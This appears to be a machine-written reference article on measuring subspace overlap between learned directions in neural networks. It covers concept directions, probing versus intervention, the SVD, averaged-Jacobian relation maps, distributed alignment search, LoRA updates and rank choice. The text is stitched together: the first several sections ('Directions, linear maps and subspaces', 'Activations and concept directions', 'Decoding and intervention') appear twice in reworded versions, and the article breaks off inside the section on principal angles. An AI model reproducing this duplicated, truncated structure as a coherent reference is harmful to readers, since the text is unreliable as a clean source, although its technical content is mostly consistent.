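# Subspace overlap statistics for comparing learned directions across conditions in neural networks

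## Directions, linear maps and subspaces inside a network

Subspace overlap measures how far two subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts) of one vector space coincide, from 0 when they are perpendicular to 1 when they are identical. Researchers who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs use it to compare what a network does under different conditions. For example, they might learn one set of directions from geography questions and another from biology questions, and take a high overlap as a sign that the network handles both in the same way. Overlap is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because a value of 0.1 can be surprisingly large or small depending on the dimension of the space, the amount of data and how one measures angles.

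### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of d numbers called an activation. An activation can be treated as an arrow from the origin in a d-dimensional space, the activation space of that layer and token position. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used four models with d ranging from 3,072 to 5,120. The formulas for length and angle in these spaces are the same as in three dimensions.

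A concept direction is a vector in activation space associated with a concept, such as "is in Asia". The idea goes back to word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" runs roughly parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man", so that one arrow can stand for the step from male to female. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people mean at least three things when they call a concept linearly represented:

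- The differences between matched pairs all lie along a common line.
- A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates fitted to labelled examples, recovers the concept.
- Adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

Nothing guarantees in advance that one vector will do all three jobs.

Not every concept has a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list findings of circular arrangements for the days of the week and spirals for numbers. They also describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which probe accuracy depended on how the concept was defined. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones were 62 to 75% accurate, while probes trained to tell "my" discs from "your" discs, using the same discs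 with different labels, reached 99% at the fourth layer. "The direction for a concept" therefore means a direction found in one model, at one layer, with one definition and one dataset.

### Decoding and intervention

Decoding a concept means identifying it from an activation. The simplest method takes the inner product of the activation with each candidate direction (the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products) and picks the direction with the largest result, without running the network any further. If the activation for "Osaka" has a larger inner product with "part of Japan" than with "part of France" or any other candidate, the decoder outputs Japan.

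In an intervention, the researcher edits the activation, lets the network's remaining layers run, and observes the output. For example, Sakata and colleagues give the network the prompt "Paris is part of", subtract the direction for France from the activation, add the direction for Germany, and check whether "Germany" becomes the more likely continuation. A direction is causally effective if changing the activation along it changes the output as intended.

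A probe can decode a label from an activation even when intervening on what it decodes doesn't change the model's output. The probe needs only a correlation between the activation and the label, and later layers may not use whatever carries that correlation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with a direct test, which finds the decodable direction with a probe, removes it from the activations, and measures how much the model's performance changes. Intervention can also change the output where decoding fails. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both mismatches in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the parts of the activation that belong to the objects, but swapping those parts for others no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers,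 such swaps flipped the prediction, although probes there recovered little about the count.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between decodability and causal effect for a probe that decodes truth from Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study split the model's activations into 16,384 learned features and ranked them by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False answer responds to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. I would not rely on the exact ratio, since this is one probe on one task and the difference between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5% on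 held-out statements. The order of the three groups held across five reruns.

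## Directions, linear maps and subspaces inside a network

Subspace overlap measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far two subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts) of the same vector space coincide. It is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are identical. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, use it to compare what a network does under different conditions. For example, they might learn one set of directions from geography questions and another from biology questions, and take a high overlap as a sign that the network handles both in the same way. Overlap is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because a value of 0.1 can be surprisingly large or small depending on the size of the space, the amount of data and the method of measuring angles.

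### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can be treated as an arrow from the origin in a d-dimensional space, the activation space of that layer and token position. The four models studied in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) have d between 3,072 and 5,120. The formulas for length and angle in these spaces are the same as in three dimensions.

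A concept direction is a vector in activation space associated with a concept, such as "is in Asia". The idea goes back to word vectors, where the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is roughly parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man", so one vector can represent the change from male to female. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that people who call a concept linearly represented may mean different things. Some mean that the differences between matched pairs lie along a common line. Others mean that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates fitted to labelled examples, recovers the concept. Still others mean that adding a fixed vector to the activation changes only that concept in the output. The same vector won't necessarily work for all three.

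Not every concept has a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists findings that days of the week are arranged in a circle and numbers in a spiral. It also describes an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which the accuracy of linear probes depended on how the concept was defined. Probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were 62 to 75% accurate, while those trained to distinguish "my" discs from "your" discs reached 99% at the fourth layer. "The direction for a concept" is therefore shorthand for a direction found in one model, at one layer, with one definition and one dataset.

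### Decoding and intervention

Decoding a concept means reading it off an activation. The simplest method takes the inner product of the activation with each candidate direction (the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products) and picks the direction with the largest result, without using the network's later layers. For example, if the activation for "Osaka" has a larger inner product with "part of Japan" than with any other candidate, the decoded concept is "part of Japan".

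In an intervention, the researcher edits the activation, runs the remaining layers, and observes the output. For example, Sakata and colleagues use the prompt "Paris is part of", subtract the direction for France, add the one for Germany, and check whether "Germany" becomes the more likely continuation. A direction is causally effective if changing the activation along it changes the output as intended.

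A probe can decode a label from activations even if the later layers don't use that information, because it needs only a correlation between activation and label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with a test that removes the direction found by a probe from the activations and measures how much the model's performance changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that decodability and causal effect differed by layer in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping in activations from another image at those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, such swaps flipped the prediction, although probes there recovered little about the count.

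Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe decodes and what affects the model's answer, using a truth probe on Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into 16,384 learned features and ranked these twice, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's True/False answer responds to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The exact ratio deserves little weight because it comes from one probe on one task, and on held-out statements the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%. The order of the groups was the same across five reruns.

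### A linear map and its singular value decomposition

Projecting an activation onto a single direction gives one number. Getting from a city to its country requires a function that takes in a whole activation and returns another vector. The simplest such function is a linear map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix W. Researchers fit W to data or compute it by averaging the network's derivatives. W might have 4,096 by 4,096 entries, and no single entry means much.

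The singular value decomposition (SVD) puts the table into a readable form. Agron (2026), in *Singular Value Decomposition*, explains it with a picture. Feed a two-dimensional map every arrow of length one, and the tips of the outputs trace an ellipse. The long and short axes of the ellipse are perpendicular, as axes are. Less obviously, the two input arrows that land on them are perpendicular too, although linear maps generally spoil right angles. The same holds in any number of dimensions. Every matrix therefore factors as

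W = U diag(s) Vᵀ

where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions of length one, the columns of U are the perpendicular output directions they land on, and the non-negative numbers in s, in descending order, are the strengths, or singular values, by which the map stretches each input direction on the way.

As a toy example, the map W_A takes an activation space with d = 3 to two output numbers and has rows (3, 0, 0) and (4, 5, 0). The matrix formed by its first two columns has the same strengths and input directions as a worked example in *Mathematics for Machine Learning and Data Science* (2023). The column of zeros and all arithmetic on toy maps from here on are original to this reference.

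| Input direction (column of V) | Strength | Output direction (column of U) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 3√5 ≈ 6.71 | (0.32, 0.95) |
| (−0.71, 0.71, 0) | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (−0.95, 0.32) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | none |

The activation (2, 0, 7) has inner products of 1.41 and −1.41 with the first two input directions. Multiplying these by the corresponding strengths gives 9.49 and −3.16. Scaling the output directions by these numbers gives (3, 9) and (3, −1), which add up to (6, 8), the same result as multiplying the activation by W_A directly. Researchers say a map "reads" a direction if moving the activation along that direction changes the map's output. W_A does not read the third coordinate, so the 7 has no effect on the output.

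The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero strengths, here two. Matrices estimated from data rarely have strengths of exactly zero, so researchers choose a rank r to keep and discard the weaker directions. The r input directions that remain span the right singular subspace, so called because V is on the right of the formula. Some papers use the opposite convention. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, the left singular vectors are the input directions and the right ones are the output directions. Comparing published subspaces therefore requires first checking whether the activation multiplies the matrix from the left or the right.

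### Why the comparison is between subspaces

A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of vectors. A basis is a smallest set of vectors that produces the whole subspace in this way, and it is orthonormal if its vectors have length one and are mutually perpendicular. The dimension of a subspace is the number of vectors in a basis, which for a right singular subspace equals the rank kept. V_A is the matrix whose r columns form an orthonormal basis for condition A's subspace.

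Comparing two maps' input directions one by one can miss that they span the same subspace. For example, let a second toy map W_B have rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Its input directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and each makes an angle of 45° or 135° with each of W_A's, so no direction on one list matches a direction on the other. Yet both maps depend only on the first two input coordinates. Their input directions are different bases for the same plane, which has infinitely many bases.

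Real singular vectors are unique up to sign only when all the singular values differ, as *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) notes. When two singular values are equal, any perpendicular pair in the plane of their vectors is equally valid. When they are close, a little noise in the data can rotate the pair within that plane. The plane itself can remain stable if its singular values are well separated from those the researcher discards.

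Projecting an activation onto a subspace keeps the part that lies inside the subspace and drops the part perpendicular to it. The matrix P = V_A V_Aᵀ does this. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P, and I − P, where I is the identity matrix, keeps the part that P drops. Any other orthonormal basis of the same subspace has the form V_A Q, where Q is a rotation or reflection with QQᵀ = I. Its projection is V_A QQᵀ V_Aᵀ, which equals P. For both W_A and W_B, P turns (2, 0, 7) into (2, 0, 0). A comparison built on projections therefore does not depend on which basis the software returned.

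The drawback is that the subspace does not record how much each map stretches each direction. W_A stretches its strongest input direction three times as much as its other one, while W_B stretches its strongest only twice as much. With r = 1 the two subspaces would no longer match, because the maps' strongest input directions lie 45° apart.

### The question, and what would answer it

Suppose a researcher learns one linear map that takes cities to their countries, such as "Osaka" to "Japan", and separately learns another that takes animals to their classes, such as "dolphin" to "mammal". Both maps move up one level in a hierarchy, so the researcher can ask whether they read the same part of activation space. Sakata and colleagues asked this about five domains, from places to research topics, but the same question applies to two languages, two tasks or two training runs.

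A researcher who finds a high overlap hopes to conclude that the network uses one general mechanism for "belongs to", whether the subject is cities or dolphins. If so, a direction learned where labels are plentiful might also work where they are scarce, and an edit designed for geography might work for biology. A low overlap suggests that each domain has a separate mechanism. The researcher would then have to learn each map separately, but might be able to edit how the model handles cities without changing how it handles animals.

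An overlap score alone does not show whether agreement is substantial. It has to be compared with the lowest possible score and the score expected by chance. Suppose a third toy map reads the first and third coordinates. Its plane shares a line with W_A's, which gives an overlap of one half. This is the lowest possible score, because any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share at least a line. A small overlap can also be well above chance. In the truth-probe experiment, 12 features out of 100 were shared, whereas Tiwari and colleagues calculate that chance would have produced 0.61 shared features.

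A low overlap can also come from the estimation method. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used two methods to estimate a subspace for gender in the language model BERT. A classifier could decode gender from either subspace as accurately as from the full activation, but one method left a lot of gender information outside its subspace. If a network holds redundant copies of the same information, two conditions could share all of them and still yield different subspaces because each estimate captured a different copy.

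To compare two conditions, the researcher first derives a subspace for each from its learned map, choosing how many directions to keep, and then computes the overlap from the angles between the subspaces. This overlap is compared with the level expected by chance for unrelated subspaces and with the ceiling that two independent estimates of the same condition reach, given the noise in the data. The researcher also has to choose an inner product, because angles and projections depend on it, and Park and colleagues argue that a model's training does not single out the ordinary one. Finally, the researcher edits activations in one condition along directions learned in the other and checks whether the output changes as intended.

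## Getting a subspace from a learned map

A researcher who wants a subspace for "city to country" can take it from the network's derivatives, the weights of a probe, a successful edit, differences between activations, or a round of fine-tuning. Each route ends in an orthonormal basis V_A, which goes into the same formula:

overlap(A,B) = (1/r)‖V_AᵀV_B‖_F²

Here ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so the overlap is the mean squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces. The formula works for any pair of bases, but what their spans represent depends on how the bases were obtained. If one condition's subspace comes from a probe and the other's from derivatives, a low overlap may reflect only the change of method.

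### Averaging the network's derivatives

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated the model's step from a subject to one of its attributes by a linear map, which they call a linear relational embedding. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is "Miles Davis" and the object is "trumpet". Let x be the subject's activation at a middle layer and o the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the object. The network computes o = F(x, c), where c is the rest of the prompt and F is far from linear. The method replaces F as follows:

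1. Collect n = 8 examples of the relation, and put the other seven in front of each one so that the model is likely to answer in the intended form.
2. At each example, compute the Jacobian J_i = ∂F/∂x. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which output coordinate j changes as input coordinate k moves.
3. Average over the examples: W = (1/n) Σ J_i and b = (1/n) Σ (F(x_i, c_i) − J_i x_i).
4. For a new subject, predict o ≈ βWx + b. The constant β (2.25 for the model GPT-J) compensates for averaged derivatives that understate how much o changes.

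The top r right singular vectors of W are the directions along which a small change to the subject's activation moves the object's activation most. β doesn't affect the subspace, because it multiplies every singular value by the same number without changing the directions.

A linear regression from x to o also gives a matrix, but it works poorly for this purpose when there are few examples. With eight examples, the minimum-norm regression has rank at most eight, and its input directions all lie in the span of the eight training activations (a remark original to this reference). Two such regressions could differ simply because they used different cities. A single Jacobian doesn't have this limit because it captures the response to a change in any direction. In the tests by Hernandez and colleagues, the averaged Jacobian also matched the model's predictions better than a regression on the same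 number of examples.

The SVD returns a subspace even when the map approximates the network poorly. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations and found maps that reproduced the model's answer for most subjects in only 48% of them. For "company CEO", the map matched the model's answer for 6% of subjects. A subspace from that map describes a bad approximation to the network, so it makes sense to check a map on new subjects before using its subspace in a comparison.

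Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted the map to get concept directions. They averaged over all the object's tokens, read the object at an earlier layer than the last, and dropped prompts that the model answered wrongly. For each object, such as "France", they then computed

v = mean of W†(o − b), scaled to length one

where W† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse that takes object activations back to the subject's layer. On Llama2-7b these directions picked the right object 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a linear classifier and 70% for averages of the subjects' activations. Edits along them succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 69% and 55%. Sakata and colleagues use the same recipe for their hierarchies, with one map per domain and depth.

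The choice of examples strongly affected these results. When Chanin and colleagues built W from a single example, accuracy was 69% if the example's object differed from the one they wanted a direction for, and 31% if it was the same. They have no firm explanation for this. When two maps are used to compare conditions, their examples should therefore cover a similar spread of objects.

### Probe weights and differences between activations

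A probe for K classes has a K × d weight matrix whose rows span the directions that affect its output. Adding the same vector to every row of a multi-class logistic probe doesn't change its probabilities, so only K − 1 directions affect them, or one direction when there are two classes.

Difference vectors give a subspace without a classifier. The researcher subtracts activations in matched pairs, such as "king" from "queen", stacks the differences as rows of a matrix and takes the right singular vectors with the largest singular values. These span the main directions in which the activations differ, whether or not later layers respond to them. Software for principal component analysis usually subtracts the mean row first, which is a mistake here because it removes the direction that all the pairs share.

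Naowarat and colleagues, whose two gender subspaces in BERT came up earlier, compared five ways of estimating a concept's subspace from labelled activations:

- Multinomial logistic regression (MLR) uses the span of the probe's weights.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the directions with the largest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them.
- Centroid principal component analysis (CPCA) uses the principal components of the class means.
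- The covariance method (COV) uses the covariance between the activations and the class labels.
- LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, computes the same covariance after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the activations equal variance in every direction, and then transforms the result back.

The framework uses classifiers to evaluate a subspace. Retention is their accuracy on the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is their accuracy on it after the subspace is removed. Purity is their error rate on a second concept inside the subspace, so high is good, and interference is their error rate on that second concept after the removal.

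Naowarat and colleagues estimated subspaces for 39 speech sounds and for speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model. MLR and LDA had the best retention but very high leakage. LEACE did best overall. It is mathematically guaranteed to have zero leakage on the data used to fit it, but it leaked substantially on new data. CPCA and COV came close to LEACE on leakage and interference but often did worse on retention and purity.

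The definitions of these methods largely determine whether their subspaces coincide, which those grades don't show. This derivation is original to this reference. In COV, the column for class y equals p_y(μ_y − μ), where p_y is the share of examples in the class, μ_y its mean activation and μ the overall mean. The columns therefore span the differences between class means. CPCA on centred class means spans the same subspace. LEACE projects with P = M⁻¹UUᵀM, where M is the whitening matrix and the columns of U span the column space of M times the COV matrix. Multiplying by M⁻¹ undoes the whitening, so P maps activations into the COV subspace.

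Any two of COV, centred CPCA and LEACE thus have an overlap of exactly 1 if the researcher keeps every non-zero direction. They get different grades because LEACE's projection is oblique. It removes a part of the activation that is not perpendicular to the subspace, and V_A does not specify which part.

LDA instead gives the span of the mean differences after each is multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Suppose two classes differ in their means only along the first of two coordinates, and within each class the coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The difference of means points along (1, 0). LDA's direction is (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. The squared cosine between the two directions is 1/1.64, or 0.61, and would stay there even with unlimited data. Logistic regression would converge to the same direction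 as LDA if the classes were Gaussian. Two conditions with identical representations would therefore score 0.61 if the researcher used class means for one and a probe for the other.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace by editing activations during the search. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network implements, including its intermediate variables, and ask where the network stores one of those variables.

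Their example is a tiny network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the units sum to more than 1.8. For p = 0 and q = 1 the units are (−0.34, 0.94), and for p = q = 1 they are (0.60, 1.28). If the first unit stored p, copying its value from the second case into the first should change the answer to "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the researcher instead rotates both hidden states back by 20°, copies the first coordinate and rotates the result forward again, the units become (0.60, 1.28), and their sum of 1.88 gives "true". The network therefore stores p separately from q, along a direction that matches neither unit. (The arithmetic for the two swaps is original to this reference.)

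In a large network nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the procedure with a d × k matrix R whose columns are orthonormal. The researcher runs the network on an original prompt and on a counterfactual one, which gives activations h_o and h_c at the chosen layer and token. The edit replaces the part of h_o inside the span of R with the corresponding part of h_c:

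h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

The remaining layers then run on h. The target is the output the hypothesised algorithm gives when only the chosen variable is changed. For the variable "input month", patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the cross-entropy between the network's output and the target, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that produce the target.

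The matrix R can serve directly as V_A, with no SVD. But its columns have no order, because rotating them within the subspace does not change the projection or, therefore, any edit. So a researcher who has trained with k = 16 and wants eight dimensions has to train again with k = 8 rather than keep the first eight columns.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS that replaces the rotation R with any learnable, invertible function. The function maps the activation to a separate subspace for each variable, plus one for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. If the function is linear but not a rotation, these subspaces are generally oblique to one another in the original space, as with LEACE. If it is nonlinear, there may be no fixed subspace of activation space to compare.

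### Fine-tuning updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a network by adding an update ΔW = BA to a weight matrix, where A is r × d_in and B is d_out × r. The update gives a subspace for the fine-tuning task. This subspace contains directions in which training changed the network, which may differ from those the network used for the task before fine-tuning.

Comparing the factors B and A directly is unreliable because two runs can have very different factors but the same update. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out that BA equals (BG)(G⁻¹A) for any invertible r × r matrix G. The rows of A and G⁻¹A span the same subspace, so these spans are safe to compare.

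That holds only if the researcher keeps all r directions. Suppose A has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and G is diagonal with entries 3 and 1/3. Then G⁻¹A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), so the strongest input direction changes from the first coordinate to the second, although BA hasn't changed (this example is also original to this reference). A comparison that keeps fewer than r directions should therefore use the SVD of the product BA.

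Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of the weight update, and an SVD of that update tends to keep too many directions. *QuanTA* (2024) attributes this to random changes during training that are unrelated to task performance.

### Inputs or outputs

The right singular vectors of a map describe the input directions it responds to, and the left singular vectors describe the directions in which its output can vary. For the map from cities to countries, the right vectors belong to the layer that represents "Osaka" and the left vectors to the layer that represents "Japan". Both layers usually have the same dimension d, so code that compares the wrong set of vectors will run without an error.

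The right singular vectors are relevant to finding where a model stores the information that "Osaka" is in Japan, and to editing the activation of "Osaka". The left singular vectors are relevant to other questions, such as whether the maps for cities and for animals have outputs in the same subspace. *MiLoRA* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning, uses left singular vectors to compare a weight update with the weights it modifies.

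Because the two sides swap when the researcher transposes the matrix, the table gives the right place to look for each source.

| Matrix | Shape | Where to find the directions |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged Jacobian W | d × d | right vectors for the subject's layer, left vectors for the object's |
| Probe weights | K × d | right vectors |
| Differences stacked as rows | pairs × d | right vectors |
| Class means stacked as columns | d × K | left vectors |
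| LoRA update BA | d_out × d_in | right vectors for the layer's input, left vectors for its output |
| DAS matrix R | d × k | the columns themselves |

Taking singular vectors from the wrong side can give a perfect overlap score even when two maps depend on different input directions. The toy maps W_A and W_B each have two outputs and rank two, so their left singular vectors span the entire output space. The same is true of any other rank-two map with two outputs.

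W can be decomposed alone, which treats all input directions as equally common, or first weighted by how much the activations vary. *TLoRA* (2026) multiplies a layer's weights by the covariance C of its inputs. In theory the multiplier should be the square root of C, but using C itself takes less computation and is numerically safer. The top right singular subspaces from the two versions had an average overlap of 0.908 across the layers of LLaMA2-7B, and more than 0.88 in every layer. This agreement is close, but changing the multiplier still lowered the average overlap to about 0.09 below 1 on identical weights.

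### What the pseudo-inverse does to the directions

The pseudo-inverse that produces concept vectors reverses the map on the r directions kept and discards the rest. If u_i, s_i and v_i are the i-th output direction, strength and input direction of W, then

W†(o − b) = Σ (u_iᵀ(o − b) / s_i) v_i, summed over i = 1, …, r

Every term is a multiple of one of the v_i, so each concept vector lies in the span of the r right singular vectors, and averaging and rescaling keep it there. But each component is divided by its singular value, so a given amount of output produces the largest component along the retained directions with the smallest singular values.

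The division would be harmless if the map were exact. If o − b equals Wx, then u_iᵀ(o − b) equals s_i times v_iᵀx. Dividing by s_i leaves v_iᵀx, so the result is the projection of x onto the subspace. For W_A, the pseudo-inverse maps the output (6, 8) to (2, 0, 0), which is the part of the original activation (2, 0, 7) that affects W_A's output.

If o − b equals Wx plus an error e, the i-th component of the result is v_iᵀx + u_iᵀe / s_i. An error of length one moves the result by 0.15 along W_A's strong output direction (strength 6.71) and by 0.45 along the weak one (strength 2.24). In a real map, the strengths vary much more widely and the errors are not small. For four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the actual change in the output between two subjects was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times the change W predicted. They use a low-rank inverse because, in the full inverse, the noisy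 directions with tiny strengths outweigh the meaningful ones.

Truncation removes the worst directions, but the weakest survivors still get the largest multipliers, and an unweighted overlap ignores this. Take two maps with r = 200 that share 190 input directions of strength 1, while the other ten, of strength 0.05, are perpendicular between the maps. Their overlap is 0.95. Now let o − b have components of equal size along all 200 output directions. The 190 shared directions contribute 190 to the squared length of the concept vector, and the ten others contribute 10 × 400 = 4,000. About 95% of the vector's squared length then lies in directions that the other map doesn't share. An edit built from this vector could fail in the other condition in spite of the near-perfect overlap. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation is original to this reference.)

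The similarity score in *LoRA-X* (2025) uses the singular values but gives strong directions more weight, the reverse of what the pseudo-inverse does. The paper questions whether the score suits its intended use, moving fine-tuning updates between models, because an update can amplify features with very small singular values.

A more direct check is to compute ‖V_Aᵀv‖² for each unit-length concept vector v from one condition, which gives the share of v's squared length inside the other condition's subspace. This also corrects for the mismatch in dimension between the subspaces and the span of the concept vectors. The city-to-country relation in the data of Hernandez and colleagues has 21 possible countries, so its concept vectors span at most 21 dimensions, but Chanin and colleagues keep 192 directions of the map. The overlap between two 192-dimensional subspaces therefore mostly reflects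 directions that aren't needed to represent any concept vector.

### How many directions to keep

One way to choose r is to vary it and see where the map works best. Chanin and colleagues found that performance on Llama2-7b peaked near rank 200 out of 4,096, and Sakata and colleagues report peaks at 150 to 250. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found that edits became more successful up to about rank 256 and less successful beyond that, while the map's predictions stayed about equally good.

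Such a peak occurs where the benefit of one more direction stops outweighing the noise that the inverse amplifies. Its position also depends on how accurately the researcher has estimated W, so it is not a direct measure of how many dimensions the model uses to store the relation. For the relation from names to gender, the best rank in GPT-J was 17, even though the relation has only two possible answers and one direction is enough to separate two classes.

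Another common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, collected activations while models guessed words from descriptions. They kept the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in each layer and measured the overlap between layers. Their matrix holds activations, not a learned map, so its subspace covers the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not they are relevant to the task. For a learned map, the equivalent rule is to keep enough directions to reach a fixed share of the sum of squared strengths.

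The rule often gives the compared conditions different ranks. In Llama-3.1 70B, Xu and colleagues saw the number of components rise sharply in the middle layers. In the toy maps, the strongest direction holds 90% of the squared strength in W_A and 80% in W_B, so a threshold of 85% keeps one direction of W_A and two of W_B. The line from W_A lies inside the plane from W_B, so dividing by the smaller rank gives an overlap of 1, and dividing by the larger gives 0.5.

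Testing a subspace on held-out data shows whether it fits only the examples used to find it. Naowarat and colleagues use three separate datasets to estimate the subspace, train the classifier that tests it, and score that classifier. A 40-dimensional speaker subspace scored close to the optimum when the subspace and the classifier were fitted to data from the same 40 speakers, but much worse when the classifier had to tell 40 other speakers apart.

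Held-out scores don't always have a peak, though. As Naowarat and colleagues raised the dimension of the speaker subspace to 700, it captured speaker identity better but also captured more information about speech sounds. The best dimension then depends on how much contamination the researcher will accept. Using DAS, Feucht and colleagues tried k from 1 to 8 for months and weekdays and from 1 to 16 for hours and addition. The largest k was usually best, so the limits of the search largely determined the result. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the search with Boundless DAS, which uses a mask with values between 0 and 1 to learn how many dimensions to swap, though this number can still differ between conditions.

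Choosing the best rank separately for each condition also makes the overlaps hard to compare. The best ranks for the relations in GPT-J range from 17 to 243. For the two relations at these extremes, an overlap divided by the larger rank could not exceed 17/243, or about 0.07, even if one subspace contained the other. It is safer to use one r for all conditions, even though it is not the best for each.

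Using the same rank for every map can still separate directions of nearly equal strength. If a map has strengths 3, 2.01 and 2.00, a rank of two keeps the second direction and drops the third, but noise can swap them. Two estimates from the same condition could then have an overlap of only 0.5, whereas at rank three their overlap would be 1.

When r exceeds d/2, any two r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space must overlap. They share at least 2r − d dimensions, so their overlap is at least 2 − d/r. With d = 4,096 and r = 3,000, the minimum overlap is 0.63. When r = d, both subspaces are the whole space and the overlap is 1.

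No single rank avoids all of these problems, so a comparison should report overlap at every rank, with the same r on both sides. W_A and W_B have the same plane but different strongest directions, and their curve is 0.5 at r = 1 and 1 at r = 2. A curve that starts high and falls suggests that the conditions share their strongest directions and little else. A dip at one rank that disappears at the next suggests that the cutoff fell between directions of nearly equal strength. A slow climb towards 1 may be due only to the growing dimension of the subspaces. The plot should also mark the range of ranks at which the maps perform well, since overlap outside that range involves directions that contribute little to the task. With DAS, each point on the curve requires a new training run.

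Comparing subspaces at many ranks goes back at least to *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* fine-tuned the same model with updates of rank 8 and rank 64, then compared the top i directions of one with the top j of the other for every i and j, dividing the sum of squared cosines by the smaller of i and j. The comparison was meant to show that a small rank was enough because the larger update added little of use. *QuanTA* repeated the comparison with ranks 64 and 128. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, only the first few directions agreed, as expected if the task needs few dimensions and the rest is noise. On DROP, a harder reading-comprehension dataset, agreement extended to many more directions.

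The diagonal of such a grid, where i = j = r, is the curve recommended here. The other cells are useful when two conditions rank the same directions differently. If the strongest direction in one condition is only the tenth strongest in the other, the diagonal may stay low until r = 10, but the cell for i = 1 and j = 10 is 1.

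## Choosing a measure of overlap

Published studies use different formulas for the overlap between two subspaces, sometimes under the same name. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which compares the directions that represent answers in two languages, defines overlap as the mean cosine of the angles between the subspaces. This reference uses the mean squared cosine. For the pair of planes in the example below, the mean cosine is 0.75 and the mean squared cosine is 0.625, so a reader who compares numbers across papers has to check the formula first. (The calculations on example subspaces in this section, and any others without a named source, are original to this reference.)

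### Principal angles

Two lines through the origin have one angle between them, and two r-dimensional subspaces A and B have r principal angles. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in A and a unit vector in B. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between unit vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen from their own subspaces. Repeating this with vectors perpendicular to all earlier choices gives the remaining angles.

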